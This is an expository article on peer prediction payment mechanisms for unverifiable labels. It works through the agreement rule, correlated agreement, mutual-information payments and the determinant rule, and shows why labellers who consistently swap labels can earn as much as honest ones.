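# Consistently swapped labels in reward mechanisms that pay only for correlation

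## Paying for labels that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people for information that the payer cannot verify. The payer collects answers from several people and sets each person's pay by comparing their answers with everyone else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the idea in 2005. Its usual applications are image labelling, restaurant reviews and online courses in which students grade one another's work.

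These payments reward statistical dependence between labellers' answers, regardless of what the words mean. If everyone who sees a cat writes "dog" and everyone who sees a dog writes "cat", the answers are as closely related as honest ones and can earn as much. Anyone who designs or audits these payments needs to know when swapped labels can be mistaken for honest ones, how likely labellers are to swap them, and what it takes to prevent this.

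### The setting

Suppose a company wants to know which images in a large batch are violent, but has no answer key. It hires two labellers, Alice and Bob, and asks each to answer "yes" or "no" for some of the images. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) uses this question as an example of a two-label task, and the model here largely follows that paper.

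A labeller's *signal* is what she privately observes about an image. Her *report* is the label she submits, which may differ from her signal. Looking at an image takes effort, and a labeller who doesn't look has no signal.

A *strategy* is a labeller's way of turning signals into reports. With two labels, only four strategies involve no randomness: report the signal (honesty), report its opposite (the flip), always answer "yes", or always answer "no". Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, showed that every randomised strategy is a weighted mixture of these four. A strategy is *uninformed* if the reports have the same distribution whatever the signal, as with a constant answer or a coin toss.

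The *prior* is the probability distribution that generates the labellers' signals. In this example, both labellers see no violence with probability 0.40, both see violence with probability 0.30, and the two ways of disagreeing have probability 0.15 each. Each labeller therefore sees no violence in 55% of images and violence in 45%. The labellers know the prior, but the payer does not have to know it.

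The model also assumes that each image's pair of signals is drawn independently from this same prior. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) shows why this matters, using an example of three yes-or-no tasks that did not all share one prior. Under a close relative of the rule described below, honest labellers lost money on average, while a labeller who always gave the same answer made a profit.

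An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per labeller, such that nobody can raise their own expected pay by changing only their own strategy. A payment rule should at least make honesty an equilibrium, but it can have many equilibria, and some may pay labellers more than honesty does.

### Why raw agreement fails

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays one unit whenever Alice and Bob give the same answer to the same image. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players described the same picture and scored if their descriptions matched. To hinder collusion, the designers paired players at random for each picture and banned some words.

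Under the prior above, honesty is an equilibrium of output agreement. If Alice sees violence, Bob also sees it with probability 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. If she sees none, he also sees none with probability 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. In both cases, if Bob is honest, Alice is most likely to match him by reporting what she saw. But two honest labellers match on only 70% of images, while two who always answer "no" match on all of them without looking at any. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes the same problem, in which honesty can be an equilibrium but labellers who agree on one fixed answer collect the maximum payment.

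When one label is rare, honesty stops being an equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob both see violence in 2% of images, only Alice sees it in 4%, only Bob sees it in another 4%, and neither sees it in the remaining 90%. When Alice sees violence, she should expect Bob to answer "no" two times out of three, so she does better to answer "no" herself. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types only "lynx", because the partner probably won't know the species. He calls such games guessing games in disguise, since the best-paid answer is a guess at the majority opinion.

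A cleverer way of scoring a single image does not solve the problem. According to Shnayder and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that with two labellers, two labels and one task, any rule that asks only for labels and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. The payer needs more information, which the labellers' answers to other images can supply.

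### The agreement rule

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying labellers only for agreement beyond what their overall habits would produce. If Alice and Bob both say "no" to every image, they agree on a shared image, but Alice's answer to one image also agrees with Bob's answer to a different one. Subtracting the second agreement from the first leaves zero. Shnayder and colleagues state the procedure as follows.

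1. The payer assigns each labeller at least two tasks, with at least one in common and at least three in total. Each labeller sees their tasks in a separately shuffled order.
2. The payer picks one or more of the shared tasks as *bonus tasks*. From the rest, the payer sets aside *penalty tasks* for Alice and different penalty tasks for Bob. Neither labeller knows which tasks are which.
3. For each bonus task, both labellers earn 1 if their reports on it match and 0 otherwise. The payer then draws one of Alice's penalty tasks and one of Bob's at random, and subtracts 1 if Alice's report on hers matches Bob's report on his.
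4. Each labeller's total is the sum over all bonus tasks.

Shnayder and colleagues give a small example. Alice labels images A and B, and Bob labels B, C and D. B is the bonus task, A is Alice's penalty task, and Bob's penalty task is either C or D with equal probability. Both label honestly and call B violent, so they earn 1 for matching. Alice answers "no" on A, and Bob answers "no" on C and "yes" on D. Alice's "no" matches Bob's answer on C but not on D, so the expected deduction is 0.5 and the expected payment is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both had given the same answer for every image, they would still have earned 1 on B but lost 1 on either comparison, for a payment of 0. The 0.5 applies only to this set of reports, and the average payment to honest labellers over many images depends on the prior.

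The shuffling in step 1 is easy to skip when implementing the rule, but without it people can earn money without looking at the images. Suppose Alice and Bob see the same four images in the same order and both answer "no, yes, no, yes" without looking. They always match on the bonus task. Of the other three images, two have the opposite answer to the bonus image and one has the same answer, so their answers on two different penalty images match only a third of the time. The pair therefore earns 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67 per bonus task, more than three times what honest answers earn under the running prior. If the images are shuffled separately for each person, the two answer patterns no longer line up, and the expected payment falls to 0.

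Frongillo (2026) found the same flaw in the determinant rule, a later design that pays according to the squared determinant of the table of two labellers' joint reports (*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*). In his example, the two labellers always see the same thing. Honest reports earn them 1/4 on average, while reporting a fixed high-low-high-low pattern earns them 1 every time.

Shuffling does not deal with a labeller whose answer to one image depends on what she saw in the others, for example if she answers "yes" less readily after a run of violent pictures. The usual guarantees assume that nobody does this. Zhang and Schoenebeck showed in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies* that under correlated agreement, which generalises the agreement rule, labellers can gain from such strategies even when everyone else is honest.

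### The delta matrix

Whether a pair of strategies pays well under the agreement rule depends on one small table. For each pair of signals, the *delta matrix* records how much more often the two occur together than they would if Alice's and Bob's signals were independent:

Δ(i, j) = P(Alice sees i and Bob sees j) − P(Alice sees i) × P(Bob sees j)

The first term describes a bonus task, where both labellers look at the same image. The second describes a pair of penalty tasks, where they look at different images and their signals are unrelated. For the running prior the entries are:

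| Alice sees | Bob sees | Probability on the same image | Probability if independent | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no violence | no violence | 0.40 | 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 | +0.0975 |
| no violence | violence | 0.15 | 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 | −0.0975 |
| violence | no violence | 0.15 | 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 | −0.0975 |
| violence | violence | 0.30 | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 | +0.0975 |

Shnayder and colleagues, who use the same distribution, round these entries to plus or minus 0.1. All four entries have the same absolute value because every row and column of a delta matrix sums to zero. Across a row, the joint probabilities and the probabilities under independence both add up to the chance that Alice sees that signal, so their differences sum to zero. With two labels, one entry determines the other three.

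The expected payment on a bonus task is the sum of the delta entries for the signal pairs that lead Alice and Bob to give matching reports. Honest labellers' reports match when their signals match, so their expected payment is the sum of the two positive entries, 0.0975 + 0.0975 = 0.195.

If Alice always answers "no" while Bob is honest, they match whenever Bob sees no violence, whatever Alice would have seen. The sum then covers a full column, giving 0.0975 − 0.0975 = 0. The same cancellation occurs for any uninformed strategy, and the expected payment is zero even if only one labeller is uninformed. Later designs keep this property. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026), which also considers two labellers and many tasks, includes zero pay for independent reports in its definition of an acceptable reward.

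The 0.195 is an average of payments that are each −1, 0 or 1. A payer who wants to avoid negative payments can add 1 to each, as Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest. Uninformed labellers also receive the extra 1, so looking at the images still raises a labeller's average payment by only 0.195. The payer has to set the money value of a unit high enough for that gain to cover the effort.

The gap shrinks when one label is rare. Suppose a share v of images is truly violent and each labeller independently judges an image correctly with probability p. An honest labeller's expected payment per bonus task is then 2(2p − 1)²v(1 − v). (Dasgupta and Ghosh omit the leading 2, which changes none of their conclusions.) Honest labellers who are right 90% of the time earn an average of 0.32 per bonus task if half the images are violent, but only about 0.06 if one in twenty is.

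### Three grades of truthfulness

Papers in this field state their guarantees in a few standard terms, which an auditor has to read closely. These terms are all defined using a *relabelling*, or permutation strategy, which means reporting every signal under a fixed one-to-one swap of labels. Honest reporting counts as the relabelling that changes nothing, and with two labels the only other one is the flip.

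A rule is *strongly truthful* if two labellers earn strictly more by both being honest than by any other pair of strategies, except that they may earn as much if both apply the same relabelling. It is *informed truthful* if no pair of strategies earns them more than honesty, and they earn strictly less if either uses an uninformed strategy. It is *dominantly truthful* if honesty maximises a labeller's expected pay whatever the others do. Honesty must also pay her strictly more than any strategy that is not a relabelling whenever she expects at least one peer with suitably correlated signals to be honest.

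The first two definitions come from Shnayder and colleagues, who also proved that the agreement rule is strongly truthful for two positively correlated labels. Kong and Schoenebeck introduced dominant truthfulness in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). The version above follows Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), which proposed the determinant rule.

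All three definitions let relabellings tie with honesty, but to different extents. Strong truthfulness permits the tie only when both labellers make the same swap. Informed truthfulness requires honesty to strictly beat only uninformed strategies, so relabellings and other misreports that still depend on the signal can tie with honesty. Dominant truthfulness allows a single labeller to swap labels among honest peers without losing pay. It also does not guarantee that honesty is the best-paid outcome overall, since, as Kong points out, a dominantly truthful rule need not be informed truthful.

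These exemptions look generous because the people who wrote the definitions were mainly worried that a payer could end up buying reports that contain no information. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) explains that in the original peer prediction method, it can be an equilibrium for everyone to report one fixed signal, and honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium. Concern about such uninformative equilibria led Gao, Mao and colleagues to run the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction mechanism, reported in *Trick or Treat*.

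The agreement rule cut the expected pay for uninformed answers to zero. It did not deter labellers from looking carefully at every image and then all reporting the opposite of what they saw. Dasgupta and Ghosh conceded in a footnote that this universal inversion is also an equilibrium and earns the same maximum pay, but they set it aside as "unnatural, and risky".

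## Working out the two-label case

A few lines of algebra confirm the tie that Dasgupta and Ghosh conceded in their footnote. They also give the expected payment for every other pair of strategies, including how much a labeller loses by flipping alone.

### One number for each strategy

Label 1 is "no" and label 2 is "yes", so signal 1 means the labeller sees no violence. Alice answers "no" with probability x₁ when she sees no violence and with probability x₂ when she sees violence. The difference a = x₁ − x₂ measures how strongly her answer depends on what she saw, and in which direction. Bob's probabilities y₁ and y₂ are defined in the same way, and b = y₁ − y₂.

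An honest labeller always answers "no" to signal 1 and never to signal 2, so a = 1 − 0 = 1. A labeller who consistently swaps the labels does the opposite, so a = 0 − 1 = −1. A labeller who always answers "no" has a = 1 − 1 = 0, and one who always answers "yes" has a = 0 − 0 = 0. Every uninformed strategy has a = 0, because the probability of answering "no" is the same for both signals.

Randomised strategies fall in between. If Alice is honest on 80% of images and flips the other 20%, then x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.2 and a = 0.6. If she answers "no" to every harmless image and to 40% of the violent ones, then x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.4 and a is again 0.6. Her reports differ under the two strategies, but she earns the same on average.

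Alice might also change her strategy, for example by flipping labels only in the afternoon. Shnayder and colleagues proved that if each labeller sees the images in a separately shuffled order, her expected pay is the same as if she applied the average of her strategies to every image. A single value of a therefore still describes her.

### Deriving the payment

The expected payment on a bonus task is a sum over the four possible pairs of signals. Each term is the delta entry for that pair multiplied by the probability that the two reports match. If Alice sees signal i and Bob sees signal j, their reports match when both say "no" or both say "yes":

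P(match) = xᵢyⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)(1 − yⱼ) = 1 − xᵢ − yⱼ + 2xᵢyⱼ

Now multiply by Δ(i, j) and add up the four pairs, one piece of the expression at a time.

- The 1 multiplies the sum of all four delta entries, which is zero.
- Each xᵢ on its own multiplies the sum of a row, which is zero.
- Each yⱼ on its own multiplies the sum of a column, which is also zero.

Only 2xᵢyⱼ survives. Let d be the top-left entry of the delta matrix. The four entries are then d, −d, −d and d, which gives:

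Expected payment = 2d(x₁y₁ − x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ + x₂y₂) = 2d(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂) = 2dab

For the running prior, d = 0.0975 and the expected payment is 0.195ab.

In their proof that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, Dasgupta and Ghosh derive an equivalent expression for the expected reward: twice the covariance of the two reports, with one label coded as 1 and the other as 0. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here d is the covariance of the labellers' signals, and their strategies multiply it by a and b. The labellers control a and b, while d depends on the images and how well people can judge them.

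### The four basic strategies

Putting the values of a and b into the formula gives the expected payment for every pair of non-random strategies. Both labellers receive the same amount.

| Alice's strategy | Bob honest (b = 1) | Bob flips (b = −1) | Bob always "no" (b = 0) | Bob always "yes" (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (a = 1) | +0.195 | −0.195 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip (a = −1) | −0.195 | +0.195 | 0 | 0 |
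| Always "no" (a = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" (a = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting matches directly gives the same numbers. Two honest labellers agree on 70% of shared images. On unrelated images they agree with probability 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505, so the difference is 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195. If both flip their labels, they still agree whenever their signals agree, so both probabilities stay the same.

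If only Alice flips, she matches Bob on a shared image only when their signals differ, which happens 30% of the time. She now says "no" to 45% of images and he says "no" to 55%, so they match on unrelated images with probability 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. Her expected payment per bonus task is therefore 0.30 − 0.495 = −0.195, which is 0.39 less than she would get by being honest. This is a strength of the agreement rule, since some later rules pay a lone flipper as much as an honest labeller.

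Flipping takes as much effort as honesty, because the labeller has to look at an image before she can report the opposite of what she saw. Paying more per unit does not break the tie either, because doubling the rate doubles the value of both +0.195 entries.

### Best responses and equilibria

For a fixed strategy of Bob's, Alice's expected payment is 0.195ab, which is linear in a. If b is positive, she earns most at a = 1, which only honesty achieves. If b is negative, she earns most at a = −1, which only the flip achieves. If b is zero, her strategy doesn't affect her expected payment. The same holds for Bob.

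Alice should therefore be honest if Bob leans even slightly towards honesty, and flip if he leans towards flipping. Both being honest and both flipping are *strict* equilibria, meaning that a labeller who changes strategy alone loses money. The remaining equilibrium is a = b = 0, where both labellers ignore the images. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) likewise finds that the two-label game has only these three types of equilibrium when the signals are positively correlated and each labeller sticks to one strategy.

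The uninformed equilibrium is a saddle point at the centre of the square of possible values of a and b, where the expected payment is 0. The payment rises to +0.195 at the two opposite corners where both labellers are honest or both flip, and falls to −0.195 at the other two. If Bob leans slightly towards honesty, Alice's best response is to be fully honest, and Bob then gains by doing the same. If he leans slightly towards flipping, the same reasoning leads both to flip.

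This account leaves out the effort of looking. Suppose that effort is equivalent to Alice losing 0.05 units per bonus task. She then gains from looking only if 0.195 times the size of Bob's lean, b, exceeds 0.05, so b must be above about 0.26 or below about −0.26. If Bob's lean is smaller, she does better to answer at random without looking. A payer can narrow the range of leans for which looking isn't worthwhile by raising the money value of a unit.

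The formula also applies when the payer matches each labeller with a random member of a large group. If 20% of the group flip their labels and the rest are honest, the average value of b is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An honest labeller then earns 0.195 × 0.6 = 0.117 per bonus task, and a flipper loses the same amount. Both strategies earn zero when half the group flips, and honest labellers lose money when more than half do.

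The outcome therefore depends on how the payer forms pairs. If pairs are fixed, one pair can report honestly while another flips its labels, and all four people earn 0.195. Feng and colleagues note that separate pairs of labellers who learn from experience may settle on different strategies. If people are matched randomly across the whole group, the smaller camp loses money, but the payments don't ensure that the smaller camp is the one that flips.

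The two strict equilibria exist only if d is positive, meaning that the labellers' signals agree more often than they would by chance. This requirement is weaker than output agreement's. In the earlier example of rare violence, where output agreement failed, each labeller sees violence in 6% of images and both see it in 2%, so d = 0.02 − 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0164. Honesty and the flip are therefore both strict equilibria of the agreement rule, and each pays about 0.033 per bonus task.

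### When violence is a matter of degree

The calculation assumes that a labeller sees either violence or no violence, with nothing in between. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* drops this assumption. In its model, each labeller's signal is a number, and she answers "yes" if it exceeds some threshold. In the main example, the number is a component shared by all labellers plus a private error, and both follow the same bell curve.

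Suppose the payer asks for a "yes" only above a high threshold, which 24% of signals exceed. A labeller whose signal falls exactly on the threshold expects her peer to answer "yes" about 34% of the time. Under the agreement rule she earns money for matching more often than the overall rate, so she gains about 0.10 by answering "yes" and loses the same amount by answering "no". Labellers slightly below the threshold face nearly the same odds, so they also gain by answering "yes". As they switch, the threshold falls, and the process stops only when labellers answer "yes" to half of the images.

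In this example the uninformed equilibria are unstable, as they are with two signals and free effort. But the payer cannot choose what "yes" means, because the distribution of signals determines the only stable threshold. The tie also remains, because if everyone keeps the threshold but swaps the two labels, the same pairs of reports match and every payment stays the same.

### Why the tie is exact

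The formula shows that honesty and the shared flip earn the same on average. In fact, they earn the same on every single set of images. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, write the labels as +1 and −1, which makes the reason easy to see. The product of two reports is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. In this notation, the agreement rule pays

½ × (Alice's bonus report × Bob's bonus report − Alice's penalty report × Bob's penalty report)

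A flip changes the sign of a labeller's reports. If both labellers flip, both factors in each product change sign, so the product stays the same. If only one flips, every product changes sign, and so does the payment.

In the example used to describe the agreement rule, Alice and Bob matched on the bonus image B, and Alice's answer on A matched Bob's on C but not on D. If both flip every answer, all three comparisons give the same results as before, and the expected payment is still 0.5. Collecting more images cannot distinguish the flipped answers from the original ones, because the expected payment is the same for both.

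Chen and colleagues use the same kind of payment to collect comparisons, such as which of two kinds of sushi a person prefers. If Alice prefers salmon to eel, other people are more likely to prefer tuna to eel than tuna to salmon. The payer therefore rewards Alice if her report, "first over second", matches another person's report on tuna against eel, and penalises her if it matches a third person's report on tuna against salmon. Chen and colleagues show that when everyone is honest, each person's best report is also the one most likely to make the three comparisons consistent, with no cycle in which each item beats the next. But reversing every comparison reverses the whole ranking and leaves it just as consistent, so people can also earn the honest payment if they all name the item they like less.

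The sign symmetry also means that a shared flip looks like a shared mistake. Dasgupta and Ghosh observe that flipping after judging images with accuracy q has the same effect on rewards as honestly reporting judgements with accuracy 1 − q. A labeller who is right 90% of the time and flips is therefore equivalent to an honest one who is right 10% of the time. If half the images are violent, two honest labellers who are right 90% of the time earn 0.32 per bonus task, and so do two who are right 10% of the time. The second pair may have misread the instructions. About 90% of their labels would be wrong, but the company could not tell this from their pay.

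### What the payer receives

Although the payments are identical, the reports themselves usually are not. When both labellers flip, the share of images on which both answer "yes" becomes the share on which both saw no violence, and vice versa:

| Alice reports | Bob reports | Probability if both are honest | Probability if both flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| no | yes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
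| yes | no | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| yes | yes | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Honest labellers call 45% of images violent, and flippers call 55% violent. A payer who knew that violent images were in the minority could detect the flip from this difference, but the agreement rule does not use it. The delta entry for two "no" reports is 0.30 − 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.0975 under the flip, the same as under honesty. The other three entries are also unchanged, so a payer who estimates the delta matrix from the reports gets the same matrix in both cases.

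The two columns of probabilities are the same only if both labels are equally common. Suppose both labellers see no violence in 35% of images, both see violence in another 35%, and each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs in 15%. Swapping the labels then leaves the distribution unchanged, so even a payer who knew the prior exactly could not detect a flip from the reports. Kong and colleagues call a prior *signal asymmetric* if its labels are not equally common, and they rely on this asymmetry to make honesty pay more than flipping.

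Their analysis concerns the original peer prediction method, in which the payer knows the prior and can pay different amounts for matches on different labels. In one of their examples, a restaurant satisfies each customer with the same fixed probability, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2/5 and 4/5. Two customers who both report satisfaction earn 0.715 each, while two who both report dissatisfaction earn 0.358. Satisfaction is more common, so when all customers flip their reports, many of the larger payments become smaller ones. On their figures, honest customers earn about 0.52 on average, and customers who all flip earn about 0.45. Flipping is also not an equilibrium in this example.

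The agreement rule pays 1 for a match on either label. Because it treats the labels equally, the payer doesn't need to know the prior, but labellers who all swap the two labels earn as much as they would by reporting honestly.

### How Dasgupta and Ghosh treated the tie

The tie appears in the main text of Dasgupta and Ghosh's paper as well as in the footnote. In proving that honesty earns the maximum reward, they show that the maximum occurs when both labellers put all their weight on honest reporting "or viceversa", meaning all on inverting. In the theorem, they claim only that honesty yields the maximum reward, which remains true when another equilibrium yields the same amount.

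One of their equilibrium theorems concerns labellers who sometimes work and sometimes guess. It shows that the only equilibria with any guessing are those in which everyone always guesses. Because the theorem assumes that nobody ever inverts an answer, an auditor can't use it as evidence against flipping.

The footnote calls universal inversion "risky" and unlikely to arise in practice. The payoff table only partly supports this. A labeller who flips while the others are honest earns 0.39 less per bonus task than by joining them, but so does a labeller who is honest while the others flip. Flipping is therefore riskier only for someone who thinks that most of the others will be honest. That belief is plausible because the labels already have ordinary meanings, but the payment rule does nothing to create it.

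Dasgupta and Ghosh also point out that flipping can pay less when some trusted labellers always tell the truth, such as teaching assistants in a course where students grade one another. In their introduction, they write that if there is any chance, however small, of meeting such a labeller on each task, full effort and honesty become "essentially the only equilibrium". However, they note in a later footnote that flipping by everyone else remains an equilibrium as long as that chance stays below some threshold, although it then pays strictly less than honesty.

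Suppose 10% of Alice's possible peers are trusted labellers, who are as accurate as everyone else, and the other 90% flip. The average value of b is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so by the formula Alice earns 0.156 by flipping and −0.156 by being honest. She would earn 0.195 if everyone were honest, but she cannot bring that about alone. Honesty earns her more than flipping only when trusted labellers make up more than half of her possible peers. This threshold is lower if trusted labellers are more accurate than the others. For example, if ordinary labellers are right 80% of the time and trusted ones 95%, it falls to 40%.

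## Rules that learn which labels match

Under the agreement rule, a lone flipper earns 0.39 less per bonus task than an honest labeller because the payer decides in advance that only identical labels match. Later designers used the reports to determine which labels match, and under some of their rules a lone flipper earns exactly as much as an honest labeller.

### Opposite tastes

The designers had a good reason for this. Suppose Alice and Bob review restaurants, and Alice tends to like the places that Bob dislikes. Her opinions still reveal a lot about his, but the two reviewers agree less often than they would by chance, so d is negative. If d = −0.0975, the agreement rule pays two honest reviewers −0.195 per bonus task. Alice could earn +0.195 by reporting the opposite of what she thinks.

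According to Kong, a payer should reward agreement between people with similar tastes and disagreement between people with opposite tastes. A payer who doesn't know the prior can't tell which case applies, so the payment has to work in both. Kong's model allows labellers to hold different beliefs about the prior, as long as each one expects the tasks to be alike before seeing them.

Two honest people with opposite tastes produce the same reports as two people with the same tastes, one of whom swaps the labels. A rule that pays the first pair in full must therefore pay the second in full too. Whether that is acceptable depends on the question. People differ about restaurants, but two careful people looking at the same violent image should usually agree.

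### Correlated agreement with an estimated table

Shnayder and colleagues introduced correlated agreement (CA), which keeps the bonus and penalty tasks but adds a *match table*. The table has a 1 for every pair of labels with a positive delta entry and a 0 for every other pair. Two reports match if their entry in the table is 1. If there are only two labels and the payer already knows that reports are positively correlated, the table matches "no" with "no" and "yes" with "yes", so CA is the same as the agreement rule.

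For a payer without that knowledge, there is a detail-free version:

1. Both labellers label the same images, and the payer splits the images at random into halves A and B.
2. In each half, the payer counts how often each pair of reports occurs on the same image, and how often each label occurs overall.
3. From these frequencies the payer estimates a delta matrix for each half. It describes the reports, since the payer never sees the signals.
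4. The signs of the matrix from half A become the match table for half B, and the other way round.

With enough images, the estimate settles on the true delta matrix of the reports. Its top-left entry is the covariance of the two reports, which is dab, so its four entries are dab, −dab, −dab and dab. Suppose d is positive. If a and b have the same sign, the table matches identical labels and the pair earns 2dab. If they have opposite signs, dab is negative and the positive entries are the two for differing reports. The table then matches "yes" with "no", and the pair earns −2dab. A single formula covers both cases:

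Expected payment = 2d|ab|

A lone flipper among honest labellers has ab = −1 and earns 0.195, the same as for honesty.

Splitting the images doesn't prevent this, because someone who always flips does so in both halves. The table from each half therefore counts the flipped answers in the other half as matches. The split does stop labellers from profiting from chance patterns in the images on which the payer scores them.

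Shnayder and colleagues proved that labellers cannot earn more by influencing the table than by being honest, apart from estimation error, which shrinks as the number of images grows. Honest labellers scored with the true table collect every positive delta entry and none of the negative ones. No other combination of strategies and table can earn more, even if the labellers could choose the table themselves. This argument shows that flipping labels cannot earn more than honesty, but it does not rule out earning the same amount.

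The formula 2d|ab| assumes that the payer computes each labeller's label frequencies separately, but Shnayder and colleagues treat labellers as interchangeable and define a single set of frequencies for both. With shared frequencies, a lone flipper still earns 0.195 under the running prior. In the earlier example of rare violence, though, an honest Alice says "no" to 94% of images and a flipping Bob to 6%, which average to 50%. In the resulting table, only Alice's "no" and Bob's "yes" count as a match, and the pair earns about 0.016 instead of 0.033.

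### The six-task example

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only one of two clients swaps its labels. One client reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 on six tasks. The other has the same information but reverses every label, reporting 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

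| Client 1 reports | Client 2 reports | Share of tasks | Share if independent | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

CA counts the two positive rows as matches and pays 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the second client had been honest, the positive entries would have been the ones for identical reports, and CA would also have paid 0.5.

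This result depends on estimating the table from the flipped reports. If the payer had decided beforehand that identical labels match, only the first and last rows would have counted, and the payment would have been −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5. So CA doesn't have this weakness when the table is fixed in advance.

The example also differs from the claim it is meant to illustrate. In the main text, Witt and colleagues describe coordinated flipping and give an equation in which both clients flip, but in the appendix example only one does. Flipping by both clients is a *shared relabelling*, in which all labellers apply the same swap, and it earns the full 0.5 even with a fixed table. Flipping by one client is an *individual relabelling*, which earns 0.5 only because the payer learned the table from that client's own reports.

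Kong and Schoenebeck use the term "permutation strategy profile" with the same ambiguity. Early in their paper, each labeller in such a profile may apply a different swap. In a later section, all labellers must apply the same swap, and "generalized" profiles cover the other cases. A guarantee that honesty strictly beats everything except permutation strategy profiles therefore protects against a lone flipper only under the later definition.

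### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck instead propose paying each labeller for the *mutual information* between her reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. The payer counts how often each pair of reports occurs and computes the measure from those counts.

One such measure adds up the absolute differences between the observed frequencies and those that independence predicts. With two labels, these differences are the four entries of the reports' delta matrix, so the total is 4d|ab|. That is twice what estimated CA pays, so with many images the two rules differ only in scale. Kong and Schoenebeck also found that the agreement rule pays half of this measure when both labellers are honest, and at most half otherwise. In the notation used here, they were comparing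 2dab with 2d|ab|, which differ only in the absolute value.

The best-known measure is Shannon's mutual information, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between each observed frequency and the frequency expected under independence, then averages these logarithms over the reports. For the running prior, it gives about 0.115 bits for two honest labellers. If one of them consistently swaps the two labels, the total does not change, because the same four terms appear in different cells of the table.

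Kong and Schoenebeck allow only measures that obey the *data processing inequality*, meaning that changing one quantity without looking at the other can't increase the information between them. A labeller's strategy is a change of this kind, because she turns her signals into reports without seeing her peer's. She therefore can't earn more than she would by reporting her signals, whatever her peer does, which makes honesty a dominant strategy.

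The same inequality implies that flipping the labels does not change the amount of information. Flipping a second time restores the original signals, so if the first flip reduced the information, the second would have to increase it, which the inequality forbids. Someone who flips their labels while everyone else reports normally therefore earns the full payment under any measure of this type.

For honesty to be dominant, any rule that treats the two labels alike and pays both labellers equally must pay an honest Alice and a flipping Bob at least as much as two honest labellers. If Alice flipped too, both would earn the full honest payment, because swapping both people's labels doesn't change what they are paid. She must therefore earn at least that much by staying honest, and Bob must earn the same as she does. Under the agreement rule, honesty is not dominant, because Alice's best response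 to a flipping Bob is to flip as well.

Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantees assume infinitely many questions. But on a small batch, two people who ignore the images will show some correlation by luck, and the absolute value turns negative correlations into positive payments. If Alice and Bob label four images by tossing fair coins, and the payer uses half the sum of absolute differences, they earn about 0.16 on average, nearly as much as the 0.195 that honest labellers would earn with unlimited images. Estimated CA avoids this by taking the table from different images, so uninformed labellers still average zero.

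### The determinant rule

Kong designed the determinant rule, also called DMI, to make honesty dominant with only a few tasks. The *determinant* of a two-by-two table is the product of the top-left and bottom-right cells minus the product of the other two. For the running prior, it is 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0975, which is d. With two labels, the determinant of the joint probabilities always equals the covariance, so for the reports it is dab.

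The payer proceeds as follows:

1. Both labellers label the same images, each in a separately shuffled order. With two labels, the payer needs at least four images.
2. The payer divides the images into two groups of at least two.
3. For each group, the payer counts the four combinations of reports, puts the counts in a two-by-two table and computes its determinant.
4. Each labeller's payment is the product of the two determinants. If there are more than two labellers, each receives the sum of these products over all peers.

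To see what this pays on average, take a group of n images. Multiplying the number of no–no images by the number of yes–yes images gives the number of ordered pairs in which the first image is no–no and the second is yes–yes. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different images, and each fits this description with probability P(no, no) × P(yes, yes). The same reasoning applies to the other product, so the expected determinant is n(n − 1)dab. The two groups contain different images, so their determinants are independent and the expected values multiply. With n images in one group and m in the other:

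Expected payment = n(n − 1) × m(m − 1) × (dab)²

With groups of five and six images, two honest labellers earn on average 20 × 30 × 0.0095, or about 5.7. Kong also gives a normalised version that divides by n(n − 1) × m(m − 1), so that the payment doesn't grow with the number of images.

Two groups are needed because the square of a single determinant is never negative, so it would reward chance correlations just as the absolute value does. The product of two independent determinants averages to zero if either labeller ignores the images.

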